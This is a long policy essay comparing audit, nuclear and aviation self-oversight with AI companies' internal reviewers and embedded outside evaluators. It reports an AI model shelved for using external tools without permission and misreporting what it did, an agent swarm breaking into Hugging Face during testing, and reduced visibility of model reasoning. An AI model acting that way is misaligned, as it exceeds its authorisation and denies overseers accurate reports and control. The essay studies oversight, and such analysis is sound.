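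Between autumn 2001 and spring 2002, accounting frauds came to light at the energy company Enron, the telephone company WorldCom and other large US companies. Arthur Andersen had audited both Enron and WorldCom, and Deloitte & Touche had given Andersen a clean peer review around the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 transferred the inspection of firms that audit listed companies to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act required inspections every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and every three years for the rest. Peer review continued for audits of unlisted companies.

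### What clients and investors learned from the new inspections

Lennox and Pittman looked for the same movement of clients under the new system, but found no significant relationship between the number of weaknesses in a PCAOB report and the number of clients a firm gained or lost. Löhlein suggests this may be because the reports give no overall grade, whereas peer reviewers had used three simple categories, and because a report that comes only every three years may soon be out of date. The board also withholds its criticism of a firm's quality control if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

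Two later studies in the same review, however, found that clients were more likely to leave firms whose inspection reports listed deficiencies. Another found that the share prices of a firm's clients moved when the board published a report on the firm. The evidence doesn't show that clients ignored the new inspections altogether, but the reports may have made it harder to compare auditors.

Auditors have mixed opinions of their reviewers. They had generally liked their peer reviewers, yet in one survey more than a third of the firms in the older programme, and almost two-thirds in a newer one, called the process more "cosmetic" than "substantial". They generally described PCAOB inspectors as competent and fair, but firms with deficient audits often disputed the inspectors' technical knowledge. In a survey of large firms, most partners thought the inspectors understood the firm's methods less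 well than its internal reviewers did. The partners may have been right, or they may have preferred reviewers who worked for their own firm.

Investors responded more clearly. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reasoned that people react more strongly to news they believe. When a company announces its yearly profit, its share price usually moves according to how far the figure differs from analysts' forecasts:

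price reaction = a + b × earnings surprise

The price reaction is the share price's unusual movement over the three days around the announcement. The coefficient b measures how strongly investors respond to a given surprise, so it should rise if they trust the accounts more.

Their first test compared US companies that used large auditors to US-listed foreign companies whose non-US auditors weren't yet subject to inspection. After the inspections began, b rose by almost 20% among the US companies relative to the foreign ones. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

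The same Act changed much else about financial reporting, so inspections might not have been the cause. The board spread small auditors' first inspections over three years, which let Gipper and colleagues also compare clients of small auditors that had already been inspected with clients of those still waiting. They again found a stronger response among clients of the inspected auditors. The increase among clients of large auditors wasn't concentrated among former Andersen clients, who had the most trust to regain. It was larger among companies exempt from the Act's new requirement for audits of internal controls, so that requirement is an unlikely explanation.

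The study measures investors' confidence, which can rise even if audits stay the same. It also compares the new system with a peer review system that had just lost much of its credibility, so it doesn't show which system investors would have preferred in a more ordinary year. Gipper had been a research fellow at the board and Leuz had advised it, though the board didn't fund the study.

### Why clients and investors may value different overseers

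The studies of clients and investors seem to conflict because they measure different things. A client choosing between two audit firms needs to know which is better. Even a crude label from overly lenient reviewers helps, as long as they are a little less lenient with the worst firms. An investor who owns shares in 200 companies can't choose their auditors. She needs to know how much to trust audited accounts in general, and a stricter inspector can improve all of them without telling her which auditor is best.

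A company's managers and its investors may also want different qualities in an auditor. The managers deal with the auditor and may prefer one who doesn't argue about the figures, while investors want an auditor who will challenge them when necessary. The company might therefore value a peer's verdict because peers understand the work, while investors worry about personal ties between the peer and the auditor.

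Shared habits also matter more to the investor than to the client. If all large audit firms use the same inadequate test for fraud, a peer reviewer from another large firm will probably accept it. The flaw doesn't affect a client's choice between those firms, because they all have it, but the investor bears the loss whichever firm the client chooses. Public inspectors may overlook the same flaw if they trained at those firms, and Löhlein notes that researchers know little about inspectors' backgrounds.

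### Five conditions that differed

The cases differ in how much one company's failure would hurt the others, what penalties companies faced, whether a regulator backed the peers, who chose the reviewer, and what outsiders could read.

| | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Audit peer review, to 2002 | PCAOB inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate | Reputation and accident liability | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation |
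| Sanctions | Insurance costs, pressure through company boards, suspension | Expulsion, never used | Loss of clients after a bad opinion | Legal penalties |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC, with its own inspectors | None that enforced the codes | SEC, which threatened to inspect | The inspector is itself a public overseer |
| Choice of reviewer | INPO assembles the team | No outside reviewer | Usually the audit firm | The board sends inspectors |
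| Published information | Industry-wide results, no plant ratings | Toxic releases, as the law required | Opinions on auditors of listed companies | Reports without an overall grade |

Common fate helps explain why an industry starts to police itself, but not why INPO worked better than Responsible Care, since both industries had it. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry was protecting its reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion without changing what factories release. Reactor owners feared for their reputation too, but good publicity couldn't have protected them from a second meltdown.

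Responsible Care lacked both usable sanctions and a regulator that enforced its codes, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered. The auditors' history suggests that the threat of regulation alone isn't enough. The SEC could push the profession into compulsory review, but before 2002 it had no inspection programme of its own to catch reviewers' mistakes. The NRC's inspectors visited the same reactors as INPO's teams and could have found what those teams had missed. They didn't always do so, as Davis-Besse showed, but an INPO reviewer who passed a dangerous plant ran some risk of exposure.

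The most direct evidence is about the choice of reviewer, because Anantharaman compared firms that had chosen their own reviewers with others in the same profession and programme. The firms that used the Institute's teams may still have differed in quality from those that didn't. But an audit firm that can replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one has an obvious temptation to do so, and so does an AI company that writes its evaluators' contracts. INPO's members can't switch reviewers in this way. For INPO's first two decades, they also had less reason to use a review against a competitor, because most had exclusive rights to sell electricity in their own areas.

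Secrecy probably made INPO's reviews more candid, because a manager can more easily admit a weakness to a visiting operator if a newspaper won't print it. But it leaves the public dependent on others who can see the reports. Two members of Congress thought the NRC could make good use of INPO's evaluations and asked the government's auditors to examine the relationship between the two bodies (GAO 1991). The insurer has a financial reason to read the reports carefully, so its willingness to cover a plant gives outsiders some evidence about the plant's safety. However, the insurer is weighing the claims it might have to pay, which are not the same as the risks to people who live nearby.

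Publishing verdicts doesn't solve the problem if the reviewers are lenient or few people read the verdicts. The chemical industry published more useful information, records of what each factory had released, but only because the law required it. With those records and the industry association's membership data, two researchers could check whether members were doing better than non-members.

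## What happens when the overseers are the developer's own staff?

An audit firm could choose a friendly reviewer, but it had to choose another firm. At Boeing, more than 1,000 of the company's own people inspect its aircraft, witness its tests and approve its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. AI companies also rely mostly on their own staff to judge whether a model is safe to release, but those staff act only for the company.

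### How Boeing's engineers act for the regulator

Congress first let the regulator delegate such work in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which 24 experts completed in February 2024. A 2005 rule change let whole organisations apply for an authorization, and Boeing has held one since 2009.

Suppose a Boeing engineer designs a fuel pump and writes a report to show that it meets federal rules. A second Boeing engineer, who belongs to the company's delegated unit, reads the report and decides for the FAA whether the pump meets them. For that task the law treats her as distinct from Boeing and requires her to act independently of it. FAA staff oversee the unit as a whole.

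Boeing still pays an engineer who does oversight work for the FAA. Her company supervisor has authority over her salary, career and the yearly assessment of that work. Boeing also ranks its engineers for furloughs, so a manager who dislikes her oversight decisions may be able to lower her ranking without mentioning them.

The case for delegation rests on knowledge and access. A Boeing engineer who does delegated work for the FAA knows how the company designs pumps, and she can raise a problem with the designer long before the government would receive a finished report. The FAA would struggle to replace her, since its employees told the panel that experienced people were also leaving the agency's own oversight of Boeing. FAA staff even asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers and quality control. The panel wanted these requests to stop because they made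 engineers report on matters that Boeing or the FAA should handle. But the requests suggest that the regulator learns things from these engineers that it can't easily find out itself.

### Pressure during the approval of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a failed sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had a financial reason to play down what was new about the aircraft, according to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the older 737, and would have owed Southwest nearly $400 million if the FAA had required simulator training.

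After a meeting in 2013, a Boeing employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it much more control over the aircraft. The FAA specialists who assessed pilots' training needs did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

At least one of Boeing's delegated employees raised concerns in 2016. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that the employee raised them inside the company but did not relay them to the FAA, and that the design did not change adequately. In a survey Boeing ran among its delegated employees that November, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, and the survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision. Claims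 Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about pressure on unit members, in June 2019 and March 2020.

Having government employees do the oversight would not have solved the whole problem. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those experts had no stake in Boeing's sales and probably judged more independently than a Boeing employee could, but they lacked the power to enforce their judgement.

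### What the 2024 panel found

After the crashes, Congress passed a law that required the expert panel. The members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, universities and other aerospace companies. They conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, analysed seven surveys and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

By then Boeing had separated the administration of the delegated unit from its design engineers and business units, and had appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". Some unit members said their leaders had started treating them differently, or had changed their assignments without being asked. Others had little or no contact with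 their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones.

The law prohibits interference with these engineers, but it defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, or as assigning them other duties that conflict with the delegated work. A disappointing pay rise fits neither part of the definition, and the manager can always give another reason for it, which may be true.

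Stricter separation also had a drawback. Some unit members and other engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss whether a design met the rules, because a heated conversation could look like interference. Early, informal advice is one of the main benefits of having an overseer inside the company, and the company loses some of that benefit if engineers become afraid to talk to her.

Boeing had an internal reporting portal, Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The managers who decided an employee's pay could also investigate her report.

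The panel's evidence shows that retaliation was still possible and that some people believed they had experienced it, but not how common it was. The panel didn't say how many interviewees described retaliation, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel asked Boeing for figures on how well its reforms were working, which could have helped settle the question, but Boeing produced none.

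In May 2024, a later Boeing survey covered about 2,100 manufacturing staff, who were a different group from the unit members. Only 47% responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Some of the others may have been neutral. The subcommittee's staff also reported that Boeing let employees in some production areas inspect their own work, and that the FAA acknowledged the apparent conflict of interest.

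Under the law that set up the panel, the FAA must now approve each new unit member individually. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion. None of them would take decisions about unit members' pay away from Boeing. The closest recommendation is that Boeing and the FAA consider keeping company supervisors out of the yearly assessment.

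The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and for each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, with the company and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If Boeing's staff pass defects that FAA inspectors would catch, the results from the two sets of weeks should eventually differ.

### Who can stop an AI model?

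No US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so a company's reviewers have only the power that the company gives them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on what happens when tests suggest that a model has dangerous abilities or may soon acquire them. In the versions they published in 2025, they divided the work like this:

| Policy | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
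|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff | Company leaders, who can reject the group's advice |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff who write and comment on reports about the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Staff who test the model | Internal councils, which approve a plan for dealing with the risk |

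OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations, but someone else decides, as was the case when Goss's clinic director commented on patient care. The group's leaders served one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. An OpenAI spokesperson said these terms would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but Scott thought that similar rotation weakened oversight among hospital physicians.

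Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had more formal power, since he shared the decision with the chief executive. But Jared Kaplan, the first person to hold the post under that version of the policy, was also a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. He was plainly competent to judge a model, but he also had a large stake in the company that wanted to sell it.

Boards of directors are somewhat less involved in the work than staff are. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release since 2024. Anthropic's policy required the two decision makers to inform the board, and a separate trust that helps choose its members, before going ahead. Directors are less likely than staff to worry about their next pay rise, but they depend on the staff who run the tests to report the results, and may have no way of knowing if those staff soften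 them.

Unlike Boeing's unit members, these reviewers have no legal duty to a regulator that overrides their duty to their employer when they assess a model. The company also writes the policy that gives them their role, and can change it.

### What earlier in-house reviewers experienced

Sociologists began interviewing technology companies' ethics staff before most of these safety committees existed. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published *Owning Ethics*, a study of the people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that these employees had to work within the industry's beliefs: that talented engineers can be trusted to sort out ethical problems, that better technology will usually solve them, and that a company can do only what the market allows. An ethics specialist would find it much easier to get a hearing for a new tool or checklist than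 for an argument that the company should not build the product.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with employees in similar jobs. They struggled to get attention for ethics when everyone's work revolved around the next product launch. Their companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the employees relied on to learn about products and influence them. Someone who raised a problem therefore often did so at personal risk, with little formal backing.

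Both studies rely on what staff reported, and much of the staff's work concerned questions such as fairness and privacy. Safety researchers at AI companies may now find it easier to get attention, because they can count how often a model breaks out of its test environment or lies about what it did, and because their companies publicly describe the risks as grave. But they still work under a launch schedule, as staff did at Boeing.

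### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own staff had tested the model. It was due to appear in the company's chatbot and programming tool in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model had improved in some respects, such as being less lazy, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

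Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, retrain the model to behave better, and use the same base model for later versions.

The decision was to OpenAI's disadvantage, which makes it more believable than an approval would have been. A company that only wanted to look careful could have released the model with a longer list of warnings. The announcement also came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company usually presents new products.

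This case is still only a partial test of in-house oversight. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so safety and sales staff may have wanted the same thing. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain did describe a trade-off, but a model that customers loved and safety staff distrusted would be a harder test.

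OpenAI was also under unusual pressure from outside. In July a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the AI software company Hugging Face. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Like INPO's inspectors, OpenAI's testers may have had more influence because the government might step in. Press accounts attribute the decision to internal testing but don't identify who made it, so it isn't clear whether the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the board or the chief executive was decisive.

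Earlier that year, staff warnings apparently had less effect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats about one such case. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers relied on The New York Times for this account. If it is accurate, the two employees had the competence and access to spot the problem, but not the power to slow the tests down.

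### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped popularise the idea of "pacing", or slowing down AI development so that safety research could catch up.

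Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the dismissals to a news story of 1 September, which reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

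OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, and denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, the messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with outside evaluators.

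The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

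Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

These accounts contradict each other on whether the three mishandled information, and OpenAI holds the evidence that might settle it. The company has good reason to guard its model designs, and a safety researcher with access to them could do it real damage. It also has a motive to get rid of employees who complain. Disappearing messages fit either account, since they would hide a leak but are also, according to Korbak, a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything to reporters.

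The effect on other employees depends less on which account is true. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so she may avoid them all. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. That is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. But it is easy to see why employees might stay silent, and clear rules would reduce that risk even if the dismissals were justified. Anthropic, for example, has told its staff they should share information with METR's evaluators except in listed categories such as model architectures.

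In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

### What the law protects

In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise them more protection than existing law provides. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, reports that people who spoke out could lose their vested shares in OpenAI under confidentiality agreements. Another group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements penalised employees who took concerns to regulators, according to The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against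 OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*. OpenAI replied that its policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its procedures.

California then passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

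The law also protects a report only if the employee makes it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. That excludes METR, Redwood Research and newspapers. Warnings from Korbak, Balesni and Wang to OpenAI's executives might therefore qualify, but the same warnings to Greenblatt would not.

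If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard would help someone whose employer gave no written reasons, but she first has to bring a case and show the connection. She may also find it hard to argue that weak monitoring during a test is a "specific and substantial danger" before anything has gone wrong. In some cases, it is easier to report that her employer has broken its own published rules, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

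Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Boeing's employees complained that they often never heard what happened to their reports, and monthly updates would address that. They also doubted that Boeing's channel was anonymous, and a law can't easily remove that doubt. OpenAI employees might have the same doubt if their colleagues had to unlock their phones.

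### Do outsiders believe insiders?

The evidence is mixed on whether in-house reviewers have their colleagues' respect. People often say that they do, but that outsiders don't believe them. Engineers and researchers may well take a reviewer seriously because she knows the work, but the people who can overrule her are usually managers with a schedule to keep. At Boeing, some unit members who raised concerns said their leaders treated them differently afterwards. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to compete with product launches for attention.

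Outsiders don't always disbelieve insiders. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers and not the company. He often criticises OpenAI, and he was giving his impression of an online argument, not survey results. But the pattern is what one would expect, because an employee risks her job by criticising her employer but risks nothing by saying that everything is fine, and may be protecting her shares when she does. Outsiders therefore have reason to give the criticism more weight, as they would a bad opinion from an audit reviewer who is usually lenient.

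Critics can have motives too. A researcher who has just lost her job may want to vindicate herself, and those who resign in protest are probably more worried than those who stay. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned in September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. His article is good evidence that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed, but to judge how representative he was, an outsider would also need to hear from colleagues who disagreed with him and were free to say so.

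Defenders of in-house review reply that only insiders see enough to judge. An overseer who learns about a system only from its developer's summaries is indeed likely to miss what they leave out. The FAA's training specialists, for example, assessed the 737 MAX without knowing that Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The reported warning about monitoring at OpenAI also supports the defenders, since it came months before outsiders had any reason to look.

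The Boeing employee who raised concerns in 2016 had inside knowledge, formal authority from the FAA and a legal duty to act independently, yet the FAA still didn't hear about those concerns from that employee. An insider's access does little to protect outsiders unless the insider can safely report problems to someone able to act on them. On paper, Boeing's unit members could report to a regulator with the power to ground the aircraft. An AI safety researcher in California who reports outside the company is protected only when reporting to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and only about dangers grave enough to meet the law's definition.

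## Do outside specialists working inside an AI company make oversight credible?

Boeing's unit members had access and a legal duty to act independently, but Boeing decided their pay. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company, with access to internal material, to assess its models or practices, but has a different employer. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in.

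### The promises of September 2026

Until then, AI companies mostly called in outside testers shortly before a release. Jefferson Public Radio's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary. Companies could also control what the public read about the tests. METR (2026) disclosed that when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication.

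The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, so testing before release would not have caught it. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many safety researchers think outside observers inside the company could have prevented it. That is hard to know. Two OpenAI employees had reportedly already warned executives about poor monitoring, but executives might have found it harder to ignore someone who could publish the warning.

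Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them.

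Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The company already published safety reports hundreds of pages long, but Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

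Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called giving evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei compared the plan to the way regulators place supervisors inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't replace her with someone friendlier. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and the duties Amodei listed don't include stopping a release.

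### Accenture and the evaluators' open letter

On 18 September Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards, assess whether models behave as intended, and try to make them misbehave. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

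Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The same article describes an open letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed that day, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field. The number of signatures later passed 200. The letter said that, as minimum conditions for independence, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator's pay should not depend on what it finds. The letter also called for protection from retaliation.

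Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition about other business. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Faculty published a damning report on Anthropic's models, it would be criticising a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps to sell. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it earned consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Outsiders reading a favourable report from Faculty can't rule out leniency, although the business tie doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient.

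The condition about pay is weaker than it looks, because a fixed fee doesn't depend on the current report's findings but the next contract might. An evaluator with one large client can work out that an unwelcome report could lose them future work, even if nobody mentions it.

### Who controls the report?

In October, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The report cited two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

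Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

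The worry about secrets is reasonable, because someone who has seen how a leading company trains its models would be very useful to a competitor, and the same few evaluators work with several companies. But a fact can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. One example may be the technique at the centre of OpenAI's leak inquiry, a technique that reportedly revealed less of a model's reasoning. An evaluator who could not mention it would struggle to explain why the model had become harder to monitor.

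On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

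According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from the six METR evaluators working there because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to check the team's reasoning.

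Only METR had this level of access. Anthropic's other partners, including Faculty, had less access and more limited publication rights. SecureBio, for example, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. The evaluator that Anthropic pays therefore had less freedom than METR, which would use its own funding, according to The Straits Times.

### OpenAI's four agreements

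On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research and METR specialise in dangerous behaviour by AI models. Transluce examines AI systems and the tests that companies run on them, and Goodfire builds tools for analysing what happens inside a model. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Main task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check four claims about whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
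| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training and help correct them | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

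Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run it examines and test saved versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on agreement about its scope. Transluce hoped to return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

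Goodfire's task looks the least like oversight, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but it is awkward for an assessor to have a possible buyer as a client.

Critics mostly objected that this was not the access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging tool staff use to discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

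Korbak has a grievance, and the publisher of Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which makes similar criticisms, has sued OpenAI. But the terms support them on this point. Employees don't usually need the company's permission to talk to a colleague, and they don't usually leave after six weeks. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first duty on Amodei's list.

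OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, because an evaluator may learn more about a model from training records than from office messages, but might learn from the messages that someone had decided not to run a test.

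### What readers could learn from Apollo's reports

Apollo will check four claims about OpenAI's models: that training didn't reward them for subverting human control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that they haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the assessment covers only certain models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

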